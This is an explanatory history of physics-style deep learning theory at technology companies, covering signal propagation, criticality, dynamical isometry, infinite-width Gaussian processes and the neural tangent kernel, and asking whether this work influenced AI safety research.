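# Physics-style deep learning theory teams in technology companies and their connection to AI safety

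## Who these teams were and the ideas they worked with

Physics-style deep learning theory is the study of artificial neural networks, the programs behind almost all current AI, using methods that theoretical physicists developed for gases, magnets and elementary particles. University physicists had applied these methods to simple networks for decades. From about 2016, technology companies also funded the work. Google Brain, which was then Google's deep learning research group, employed several theorists with physics doctorates, and Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and a few smaller firms employed others. The industry was also hiring researchers to make AI systems safe. It is hard to tell from outside how much the theorists and safety researchers interacted, or whether the theory changed safety work or only the way companies build and train models.

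### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple curve called the activation function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer turns the signals x into φ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b holds the biases and φ is the activation function. This notation is close to that of *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020), a review from Google Brain and Stanford. The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

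Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from a random choice of them, the initialization, and improves on it in small steps. A loss function measures how far an output is from the right answer, for instance as half the squared difference, and the average over all training examples is the training error. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss L would rise or fall if that weight moved a little, and then moves all the weights downhill at once:

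θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, ∇L for the slopes, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, but if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss may rise. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training, and on a large model each wrong guess can waste a whole training run.

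The people who run a neural network can record every weight, activation and gradient in it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to their complexity, not to hidden information. The physicist Dan Roberts, then at MIT and the software company Salesforce, used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the example in his essay *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021). The model's 175 billion parameters fill about 700 gigabytes. Someone with that file can compute the model's output for a given input and still not know why the model produces it.

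### Why physicists expected to be useful

Roberts uses a counting argument to make the case for physics. A black-and-white image of nine pixels can take 512 forms. There are 2⁵¹², or roughly 10¹⁵⁴, ways to sort those forms into two classes, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Learning works because the tasks people care about have structure. If every sorting were equally likely, a learner could only memorize its examples, which would not help it classify a new image.

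The same arithmetic applies to the laws of nature. A system of N parts allows about 2ᴺ combinations of parts that might interact, each with its own strength, which is too many for any laboratory to measure. Actual physical laws need far fewer numbers. If at most k parts interact at a time, the count drops to roughly Nᵏ. If parts interact only with their neighbours, it drops to a multiple of N. If the interaction is also equally strong everywhere, a handful of numbers is enough for a system of any size. Roberts calls this property sparsity. He reasons that since neural networks succeed at their tasks, they too should have a sparse description in some better set of variables than the raw weights, and he called on theoretical physicists to look for it.

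The counting is sound, but the step from physics to networks is less secure. A network's success shows that the data, the network or both have structure, but not that the structure is simple enough to write down. Physicists can rely on an experiment giving the same result here as on the moon, and nobody has found a comparably strong rule for photographs or English prose. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about the whole enterprise, concede that researchers have not yet found a simple way to characterize data distributions.

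### Three habits from physics

What the theorists brought with them was mostly a way of working, and three parts of it come up again and again.

One is to let the number of parts go to infinity. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule because, with enough molecules, individual differences average out. Similarly, each neuron in a wide layer at initialization adds up many random contributions, and the sum follows a Gaussian distribution if the initial weights shrink suitably as the layer widens. Radford Neal described this in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, and other researchers later extended it to many layers. In the infinite-width limit, where every layer has infinitely many neurons, the random network's outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so one number for each pair of inputs is enough to describe how the outputs vary together.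 A hundred inputs require about 5,000 numbers, whereas a generic description would need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰. Training also becomes solvable using the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that gives the effect of a training step on one input on the network's output for the other. However, in the simplest version of the limit, the network's internal representations stay as they were at initialization, so there is no feature learning, which most researchers think is a large part of why deep networks work.

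Physicists also look for critical points, the settings at which a system sits on the border between two kinds of behaviour, as a magnet does at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. Such borders matter in deep networks because small effects compound across layers. If each layer multiplies the size of a signal by 0.9, less than one thirty-thousandth of it is left after a hundred layers. With a factor of 1.1, the signal grows almost fourteen-thousandfold. The difference between two inputs matters just as much, and Bahri and colleagues describe two regimes for it. Nearby inputs merge as they pass through the layers when the initial weights are small, and move apart, as in a chaotic system, when the weights are large. Criticality is the initialization between these regimes, where information from the input is preserved through the layers. Researchers can calculate it, which leaves engineers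 with fewer settings to search through.

The remaining habit is to solve an idealized problem first and then add corrections in order of size. A real layer has some finite number n of neurons, so 1/n is small. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin, write the probability distribution of the trained network's function f as a series:

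p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

The term p₀ is the infinite-width result. They compute the next term and drop the rest, which gives what physicists call an effective theory, one that keeps the few quantities that matter at a given scale and leaves out finer detail. This works only if the dropped terms are small. The calculation showed that the corrections grow with depth, which the infinite-width limit hides, so the depth-to-width ratio has to be small. This ratio is L/n for a network with L layers of n neurons each. Ten layers of a thousand neurons give 0.01, which is close to the infinite-width case, while a hundred layers of a hundred neurons give 1, where the series is no longer much use. Feature learning disappears at a ratio of zero, and at a ratio far above one the network's behavior varies so much between random initializations that no such theory describes it.

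Meta AI's *Advancing AI theory with a first-principles understanding of deep neural networks* (2021), which announced the book, compared the infinite-width limit to a model of billiards without interactions, in which two balls would pass straight through each other. In this analogy, the corrections to that limit make the balls collide again.

### The people and their employers

Several of Google's theorists joined through the Google Brain Residency, a twelve-month programme that Google launched in October 2015 for people who wanted to start a career in machine learning research. The first class, 27 people according to Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018), arrived in June 2016. *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) lists physics among the residents' fields, alongside computer science, mathematics, biology and neuroscience. Within months,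 two of the residents, Samuel Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer, were working on how signals travel through deep random networks. Dean and Phillips presented the project as a test of whether calculation could replace large hyperparameter searches, which suggests what an employer might want from such researchers.

Jaehoon Lee moved from physics to machine learning through Google's residency program. He completed a physics doctorate at MIT in 2015, spent two years on theoretical high-energy physics at the University of British Columbia, and joined Google as a resident in 2017, according to Google Research's *Jaehoon Lee*. He stayed on as a research scientist and worked on infinite-width networks. By 2019 he was helping to organize a workshop on theoretical physics for deep learning at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) reports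 that many of the first class of residents also became full-time members of the Brain team. Another resident, Sam Smith, had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Cambridge, according to Google Research's *Google AI Residency Program*.

The other groups were much smaller, in some cases one person.

| Group | Theory work | Some members and their training |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain (later part of Google DeepMind) | from 2016 | Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (biophysics), Yasaman Bahri (condensed matter physics), Jaehoon Lee (high-energy physics); also Samuel Schoenholz and Jeffrey Pennington |
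| Facebook AI Research | from 2019 or earlier | Sho Yaida (physics of black holes and glasses); Boris Hanin as a visitor (mathematics) |
| Microsoft Research | about 2018–2023 | Greg Yang (mathematics and computer science) |
| Diffeo, a start-up that Salesforce bought in 2019 | about 2019–2021 | Dan Roberts (theoretical physics) |
| Imbue, formerly Generally Intelligent | from 2023 or earlier | Jamie Simon (physics) |

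Not everyone in the table is a physicist. Greg Yang went to Microsoft with a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, both from Harvard, according to DataSig's *Greg Yang*. He is included because of his method, which was to take networks to infinite width and study which properties remain. That work led to μP, a rule for scaling up networks, which Microsoft tested with OpenAI. Hanin was at Texas A&M University while visiting Facebook, according to Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*.

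These researchers were closely connected. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor with a doctorate in string theory who co-wrote the 2020 review, has been a visiting researcher at both Google and Meta, according to Stanford Law School's *Surya Ganguli*. *Jascha Sohl-Dickstein*, an entry in the online academic family tree Neurotree, lists Michael DeWeese of Berkeley as one of Sohl-Dickstein's doctoral advisers. DeWeese later supervised Simon.

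### What would count as a connection to safety

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI safety is a broader term that also covers misuse and reliability. Teams in this field train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, test them for deception or dangerous skills, and build monitors to catch bad behaviour in use. Some also work on interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally.

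The best evidence that theory mattered to this work would be a safety method that uses a theoretical result, such as a monitor whose design depends on an infinite-width calculation. Shared papers or staff are weaker evidence because they show only that people were in contact, which may not have changed anyone's work. A safety aim that the theorists stated is weaker still, since stating one takes little effort, but it shows what they thought the work was for.

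The documents differ considerably on that last point. Bahri and colleagues hoped in 2020 for a theory that could guide engineering choices. Meta AI's announcement a year later listed less trial and error and more powerful models as prospective benefits, but not safety. Roberts's essay touches on existential risk from AI in one footnote, where he remarks that anyone who imagines an agent with unlimited computing power should also imagine the universe it would have to live in. Yang, on a homepage from a later job at Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote that his ultimate goal included an understanding of large models robust enough to "guide safety and alignment efforts". Simon and colleagues go furthest. They name safety as one of three reasons to want a theory, because it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and they hope to support interpretability in particular. These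 few texts, written for different audiences, are weak evidence of a trend from engineering towards safety. *Learning mechanics*, by Simon's funder Imbue, gives another reason to want a scientific theory, calling it a tool for democratizing AI.

People have used the same analogy for different purposes. Facebook began its announcement with the steam engine, which people built and improved before anyone could explain it, and promised that theory would bring better engines. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, the safety researcher Hoogland (2025) also began with steam engines, but concluded that people needed the science to prevent disasters.

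Evidence about shared work has a different weakness, because companies seldom publish their organisation charts and outsiders can't see who reported to whom or who asked whom for advice. They have to rely on co-authorship, acknowledgements, job moves and the researchers' own statements. The publication index dblp lists two 2019 papers that Yang wrote with Google Brain theorists while he was at Microsoft, so working for different companies was no great barrier to collaboration among the theorists. Roberts thanks Bahri, of Google, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, in his essay. But papers and acknowledgements leave out informal advice and abandoned projects, so an absence of joint papers is only weak evidence that theorists and safety researchers never talked. Finding no theoretical results in published safety methods would be more telling, because researchers normally cite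 the results they build on.

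## Signal propagation at Google Brain, 2016–2018

In 2016, engineers who stacked too many plain layers usually got a network that would not train. Gradients travel backwards from the output through every layer to reach the early weights, and small effects compound on the way, as they do for signals travelling forwards. If the gradients shrink, the first layers stay close to their random starting values, and if they grow, the weight updates become so large that training breaks down. Researchers had known about these problems, called vanishing and exploding gradients, since the early 1990s, and the usual remedy was a rule of thumb for the size of the initial weights.

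Two rules for setting a network's initial random weights were in wide use. Glorot and Bengio (2010) proposed the first in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, which examined why gradient descent did so poorly from a random start. Their rule, called Xavier initialization after Glorot's first name, gives each weight a variance of 1/n in a network with n neurons in every layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived the second at Microsoft Research, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Their rule uses a variance of 2/n. Both rules keep signals at roughly the same average size from layer to layer, but engineers could not use them to predict how deep a network could be if its weights were somewhat too large or too small.

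### Following a signal through random layers

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how a signal changes in a wide random network. They were at Stanford and Google Brain. The calculation begins with the sum that neuron i receives before it applies its activation function:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(yⱼ) + bᵢ

Here yⱼ is the sum that neuron j received one layer earlier. The weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ²/n, and the biases have mean zero and variance v. The average of zᵢ² over the random weights and biases measures the typical size of zᵢ. Every term with two different weights averages to zero because the weights are independent, and every squared weight averages to σ²/n. That leaves σ² times the average of φ(yⱼ)² over the earlier layer's neurons, plus v.

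In a wide layer the values yⱼ follow a Gaussian distribution, so a Gaussian average can stand in for the average over neurons. If qₗ is the variance of the sums in layer l, then

qₗ = σ² E[φ(√qₗ₋₁ g)²] + v

where g is a standard Gaussian number and E means the average over it. A layer of a thousand neurons has a million incoming weights, and the recursion replaces them all with one number.

Poole and colleagues checked the recursion on networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Individual simulated networks followed the prediction closely. Whatever the size of the input, q approached a fixed value, Q, often within four layers. The deep layers of such a network therefore retain little information about an input's size, and most of what survives is how inputs differ from one another.

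### Order, chaos and the slope χ

A network can give two images different labels only if it can still tell them apart at the last layer. The derivation for a pair of inputs is nearly the same. Instead of squaring the sum a neuron receives, multiply the sums it receives for the two inputs and average again. The result is their covariance:

kₗ = σ² E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + v

The Gaussian variables u and u′ have the same variances and covariance as the two signals in layer l−1. Once both variances have settled at Q, the correlation is cₗ = kₗ/Q. It is 1 for identical signals and 0 for unrelated ones.

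Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 always reproduces itself. Nearly identical inputs may not stay that way. If their correlation is 1 − ε in one layer, with ε small, it is about 1 − χε in the next, where

χ = σ² E[φ′(√Q g)²]

and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Inputs merge when χ is below 1, the ordered phase. When χ is above 1, the chaotic phase, they drift apart until their correlation settles at some lower value. Criticality is χ = 1. For tanh this condition gives a whole curve of combinations of σ² and v, so engineers have many critical initializations to choose from. Poole and colleagues found that correlations take about twenty layers to settle, much longer than sizes do.

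*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that χ also describes gradients. Each layer multiplies the gradient's squared size by χ during the backward pass, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although in a real network they are the same weights. Even so, in random networks of 240 layers with 300 neurons each, gradients grew or shrank exponentially at close to the predicted rate. The paper attributed deviations near criticality mainly to finite width.

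Poole and colleagues focused more on what a deep network can compute than on how it trains. They fed a circle of inputs through random networks and tracked how the curve changed from layer to layer. In the chaotic phase, its length grew exponentially with depth, while in a network with one hidden layer the length can grow at most as the square root of the width, whatever the weights. This is a good argument that depth lets networks represent complicated functions efficiently, though it doesn't show that gradient descent can find the useful ones.

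### The ReLU case

With ReLU and zero biases, the calculation takes two lines. A Gaussian number is negative half the time, and ReLU turns those values into zero, so the average of φ² is half the variance:

qₗ = (σ²/2) qₗ₋₁

The slope φ′ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which gives χ = σ²/2. The critical value is therefore σ² = 2. Small deviations from this value compound quickly.

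| σ² | χ | Squared signal after 100 layers, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Xavier rule) | 0.5 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | about 0.6% |
| 2 (He rule) | 1 | unchanged |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | about 130 times |

Unlike tanh, ReLU has no upper limit on its output, so the signal never settles at a nonzero size unless σ² is exactly 2. In their 2020 review, Bahri and colleagues describe the border for ReLU as one between bounded and unbounded signals. The weight variance has no effect on correlations when the biases are zero. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) gives a closed formula for the ReLU average. It implies that a correlation c becomes (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π in the next layer, where θ is the angle whose cosine is c. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.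 ReLU layers thus always pull inputs together, but slowly, and the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the depth.

Kaiming He and colleagues had already published the factor of 2 in 2015. Schoenholz and colleagues wrote that their framework did not cover unbounded activation functions such as ReLU, which other Google Brain papers covered later. For ReLU, the most popular activation function, the physicists' theory therefore confirmed a rule that engineers were already using.

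### Predicting which networks will train

Schoenholz and colleagues added a prediction for networks away from criticality. In these networks, the correlation approaches its final value exponentially with depth l, as e^(−l/ξ), where the depth scale ξ measures how many layers the information lasts. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ. A χ of 0.9 gives a depth scale of about 9.5 layers, a χ of 0.99 gives about 100, and at χ = 1 the depth scale is infinite. They reasoned that a network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output and gradients travel back through the layers, so its depth should not be much larger than ξ, which an engineer can calculate without seeing any training data.

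They tested this on networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σ² between 1 and 4, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Networks trained up to a depth of about 6ξ on both datasets and with two different training algorithms. For χ = 0.9, that would be 57 layers.

The agreement is impressive, but the factor of 6 came from the experiment rather than the theory. Over six depth scales the signal shrinks by a factor of about 400, and the researchers had no explanation for why networks can still train after that much loss but not after more. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), a survey from outside the group, otherwise presents the same theory but puts the border at about 4.5ξ in a similar plot. The calculation predicts the shape of the trainable region well but its exact edge only roughly. It also does not guarantee accuracy on new data. The networks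 learned their training examples perfectly but got only 55% of CIFAR-10 test images right.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to discourage memorization, was a harder test of the theory. Two copies of the same image pass through different sets of active neurons and come out different, so their correlation does not stay at 1. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated that even a tiny amount of dropout removes the critical point and makes the depth scale finite. In their experiments, dropping 1% of neurons limited trainable depth to about 100 layers. Dropout also helped show whether trainable depth depends on the size of the gradients or on the correlations between inputs. Without dropout, both explanations lead to the same prediction. With it, gradients near the old critical point stay stable in size while the correlations decay. The trainable region followed the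 correlations, so keeping gradients at a reasonable size was not enough to make a network trainable.

### Dynamical isometry

Setting χ = 1 controls only the average factor by which a signal's squared size changes. A network could double the squared size along half of all directions and reduce it to zero along the other half, and the average would still be 1. The stretching factors along the different directions are the singular values of the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) calculated the full distribution of these values using free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with products of large random matrices. Its transform turns the matrix product into ordinary multiplication, so the distribution for 200 layers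 follows from the distribution for one.

A network has dynamical isometry when all its singular values are close to 1. The idea came from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), in which Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Ganguli studied linear networks, which have no activation function. They found that learning time does not depend on depth if the initial weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate signals without stretching them. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (2020) proved that linear networks train faster with orthogonal initial weights than with Gaussian ones. Even at criticality, Gaussian weights leave a deep linear network far from isometry, and with 100 layers the largest squared singular value is about 270.

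Pennington and colleagues found that whether ordinary networks share this advantage depends on the activation function. ReLU sets about half the neurons to zero in every layer, and orthogonal weights can't undo that. The largest squared singular value after 100 layers is again about 270. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so small signals pass through it nearly undistorted. With orthogonal weights and a small enough Q, a tanh network can have dynamical isometry at any chosen depth.

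To test this, the researchers trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons each on CIFAR-10. They compared tanh with σ² = 1.05, tanh with σ² = 2, and ReLU with σ² = 2, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights. In each case they adjusted the biases so that χ was 1, searched for the best learning rate, and averaged over 30 random starts. If only the average mattered, orthogonal weights should have made little difference in any of the comparisons. The theory predicted that they would help a lot for tanh with σ² = 1.05 and little in the other two cases, and the results matched this prediction with all four training algorithms. The fastest tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the slowest ReLU networks.

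This is stronger evidence than the depth-scale experiments, because the researchers controlled for the obvious explanation and predicted where the effect would appear. The evidence still has limits. Training time, which grew as the square root of depth, was measured as the number of steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Networks that started with a small but nonzero Q, rather than perfect isometry, kept their singular values closer together later in training, learned faster and generalized better. The theory of random networks did not predict the best Q, which the researchers found by experiment.

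### Ten thousand layers

Most image models of the time were convolutional. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and the number of channels, or filtered versions of the image, corresponds to width. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) showed that these networks have the same border between order and chaos as fully connected networks. But random filters that spread their weight evenly over a patch of pixels also blur the signal a little at each layer, so after many layers only patterns with almost no spatial detail remain, even at that border.

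The remedy was Delta-Orthogonal initialization, which sets all of a filter's weights to zero except those at the central pixel, where it makes the mixing between channels orthogonal. Before training, each layer therefore rotates the channels without moving anything within the image. Gradient descent can then change the weights that started at zero.

Xiao and colleagues used it to train tanh networks of 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers without residual connections or batch normalization, the two techniques that had previously made such depths possible. The networks all learned in about the same number of passes through the data. The 10,000-layer networks reached test accuracies of 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

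Further runs tested the effects of orthogonal weights and of concentrating the weight on the central pixel separately. In a 4,000-layer network on MNIST, critical Gaussian weights gave less than 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while orthogonal weights gave 95% after 10,000. On CIFAR-10, a 2,048-layer network with orthogonal but evenly spread filters reached about 70%, so concentrating the weight on the central pixel also helped. With evenly spread Gaussian weights, accuracy was already below 70% at 259 layers.

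It is a little surprising that the theory worked here, because the calculation assumes infinitely many channels and these networks had 128, for a depth-to-width ratio of about 78. With ordinary Gaussian weights, corrections to the infinite-width limit are small only at much lower ratios. The orthogonal weights and the nearly linear part of tanh probably helped, because they leave less random variation to build up from layer to layer.

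The networks' accuracy on new images stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues also trained a 50-layer network that, unlike the very deep ones, did not shrink the images early on to save computation. It reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the best tanh result they could find, from Dmytro Mishkin and Jiri Matas's *All you need is a good init* (2015). They had wanted to know whether residual connections and batch normalization make better models or only make deep ones trainable. Since plain networks could now train at any depth and the extra layers did not improve accuracy, they concluded that the two techniques probably do make better models.

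### What changed in practice

That conclusion limited the demand for their own method. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a signal can get past a layer that would otherwise destroy it. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's input using its average and spread over a batch of examples. By 2016 engineers were using both to train image models with hundreds of layers, and they no longer had to choose σ² so precisely. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, combine residual connections with a related form of normalization.

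In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019), Greg Yang, Pennington, Schoenholz and two co-authors applied the same kind of calculation to batch normalization and found that it makes gradients explode in deep networks without residual connections. No choice of weight variance or activation function removes the explosion, although keeping the network close to linear reduces it. Their experiments confirmed that very deep networks of this kind do not train with common initializations. Researchers were still looking for a form of batch normalization without this problem in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023). Yang and Schoenholz had also extended the theory to residual connections in *Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017). Engineers were already using both batch normalization and residual connections when the theorists explained them.

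The four main papers changed initialization practice less than their results might suggest. Xavier's rule is the critical point for tanh with zero biases, and He's rule is the critical point for ReLU, so the papers helped explain why the default settings work but did not change them. They added a way to calculate critical settings for other activation functions and nonzero biases, a warning about dropout in very deep plain networks, and orthogonal initialization for convolutional layers, which Google made available in TensorFlow. Tanh networks did not displace ReLU, which Bahri and colleagues still listed among the most popular activation functions in 2020.

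The same review makes the larger claim that finding critical initializations had helped in designing activation functions, initialization schemes and architectures. Several of its authors had done the work themselves, and they were writing about extremely deep networks, where the claim is easiest to support. For ordinary models the effect was mostly indirect. The method of following a few averages through a wide network lasted longer than the initialization schemes. Yang's Tensor Programs, a later series of papers on wide networks, grew out of this method, and Roberts and Yaida made criticality a central part of their book.

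None of the four papers gives a safety motive in its main text. Poole and colleagues wanted to explain the advantage of depth. Schoenholz and colleagues complained that network design was as much art as science and hoped theory could inform it. Pennington and colleagues wanted faster learning, and Xiao and colleagues wanted to separate what makes a network trainable from what makes it accurate. Conference papers rarely discuss wider motives, so the omission is weak evidence about what the researchers cared about. The closest link to safety in the 2020 review is a passing remark that the theory had given some insight into adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer.

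## Infinitely wide networks and where the theory failed, 2017–2020

The signal-propagation papers predicted whether a wide network would train. From 2017, researchers at Google Brain and several universities used the same averages to predict what the network would learn, including its outputs on inputs that weren't in the training data. Their formulas are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Over the next three years, they tested the formulas on real networks and found that the accuracy depended on the type of network and the learning rate. Jaehoon Lee was the first author of three of Google's papers on the subject, from 2017, 2019 and 2020.

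### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

Neal (1994) solved the case of one hidden layer while working on Bayesian learning. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible answers before any data arrive. Neal argued that a prior over a network's weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the prior over functions that it implies.

Each output of such a network is the sum of its n hidden neurons' activations, each multiplied by a random weight. Every hidden neuron has its own incoming weights, so for a fixed input the terms are independent and have the same distribution. If the output weights have variance σ²/n, the sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows, by the central limit theorem. The network applies the same weights to every input, so its outputs for different inputs are correlated. The theorem also covers this case, and the outputs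 for any list of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Since the average output is zero, the covariances between outputs, given by a function called the kernel, describe the process completely.

The neurons in a second hidden layer all receive signals from the same first layer, but they are still independent in the infinite-width limit. Any two of them have separate random weights with mean zero, so their covariance is zero. In the limit they are also jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The next layer therefore also adds up independent contributions, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

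In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) made this argument for deep networks. The resulting kernel obeys the same layer-by-layer formula that Poole and colleagues had used to follow the covariance of two signals. The argument requires each layer to become infinitely wide before the next one starts to grow, but the layers of a real network usually have similar widths. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), mostly at Cambridge, proved the result for layers that grow together. Their proof covers any activation function that grows no faster than a straight line, including ReLU and tanh.

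A Gaussian process can learn from examples without gradient descent. Let X be the training inputs and y their targets. Ignoring noise in the targets, the average prediction for a new input x is

K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where K(X, X) is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. With a single training example whose output has a correlation of 0.6 with the new one and the same variance, the prediction is 0.6 times the training target. The variance that remains is 1 − 0.6², or 64% of what it was. Every prediction thus comes with an estimate of its own uncertainty.

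Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way. With 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the best Gaussian process got 55.7% of test images right and the best trained network got 53.1%. On MNIST the two were almost equal, at 98.8% and 98.6%. The trained networks came closer to the Gaussian process as they got wider, and the Gaussian process did best near criticality. Its uncertainty estimates were strongly correlated with its errors, and Lee and colleagues suggested using the estimates to predict failures in critical applications.

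They remarked that learning representations, supposedly the source of networks' power, had given the trained networks no clear advantage. That holds for the fully connected networks they tested, but such networks are poor at recognizing photographs, and the convolutional networks of Xiao and colleagues soon did much better on the same images.

### Why training becomes linear

The Gaussian process describes a random network, or one in which only the last layer learns. For training all the layers, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced a second kernel. They worked at universities in Lausanne and London, not at a technology company. Their kernel multiplies the slopes of the output at two inputs and adds up the products over all weights and biases:

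Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

This sum appears as soon as one asks what a training step on x′ does to the output for x. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes each weight θₚ by −η(f(x′) − y′) ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ, where y′ is the target. A small change in θₚ alters f(x) by that change times ∂f(x)/∂θₚ. Adding up the effects of all the weights gives

change in f(x) = −η Θ(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′)

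This is true of any network when the steps are small, but it normally doesn't help much, because Θ depends on the weights and changes when they change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, Θ doesn't depend on which random weights the network started with and stays constant during training.

A simple network with one input, equal to 1, and a target of 0 shows why. Its n hidden neurons have no activation function. If wⱼ and aⱼ are the weights into and out of neuron j, all with variance 1, the output is f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ. The kernel is then a single number, λ = (1/n) Σⱼ (aⱼ² + wⱼ²), which starts close to 2. Suppose n is 10,000, the output is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step moves a typical weight by only about 0.001, but the output falls to 0.8 because all 20,000 weights move in directions that reduce the error. The kernel changes by only about 0.00004.

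When the weights move this little, a straight-line approximation around their starting values θ₀ is enough:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ is the network at initialization and ∇f₀ its slopes with respect to the weights. The formula is linear in the weights, although f can still be a complicated function of the input. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that wide networks follow it throughout training if the learning rate is small enough, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. After t steps of gradient descent, the errors on the training examples are

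f(X) − y = (I − ηΘ)ᵗ (f₀(X) − y)

where Θ is now the table of kernel values for the training examples and I is the identity matrix. For a new input x, the prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ [I − (I − ηΘ)ᵗ] (y − f₀(X))

The term in square brackets gives the share of the initial error that training has removed so far, and the factors before it carry that correction over to x. One can calculate the result without running the training.

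The table Θ splits the training error into separate patterns, or modes, each with its own eigenvalue λ. At every step, gradient descent multiplies a mode's error by 1 − ηλ. With an eigenvalue of 2 and a learning rate η of 0.1, as in the small network, the factor is 0.8, and about 11% of the error is left after ten steps. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.02 still has 98% of its error after ten steps and needs about 1,100 to reach 11%.

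Real data produce large differences of this kind. Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode is nearly the same for all images, and the network learns it about forty times faster than the second. Modes with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier, so the theory also supports stopping training early.

Lee and colleagues tested the linear formula on networks of realistic size in 2019. One was a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its outputs and accuracy closely followed those of its linear version. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might behave this way. But they used small learning rates and very wide layers, which favour the theory. The agreement also got worse with more training data unless the network got wider too.

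*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) had already attributed this linear behaviour, which it called lazy training, to the scale of a model's output. Almost any model with adjustable weights behaves linearly if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. If so, we can learn little from linear behaviour about what is special in deep networks.

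### The Neural Tangents library

Until 2019, researchers had to derive the kernels by hand for each type of network, which could take an experienced person weeks or months. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) automated this with a free software library. For each common kind of layer, the library has a rule that turns an operation on signals into the matching operation on kernels. A user describes a network in a few lines of code and gets both an ordinary network and its infinitely wide counterpart, with predictions at any chosen time in training. For networks with no exact formula, the library estimates the kernel by averaging over many random finite networks.

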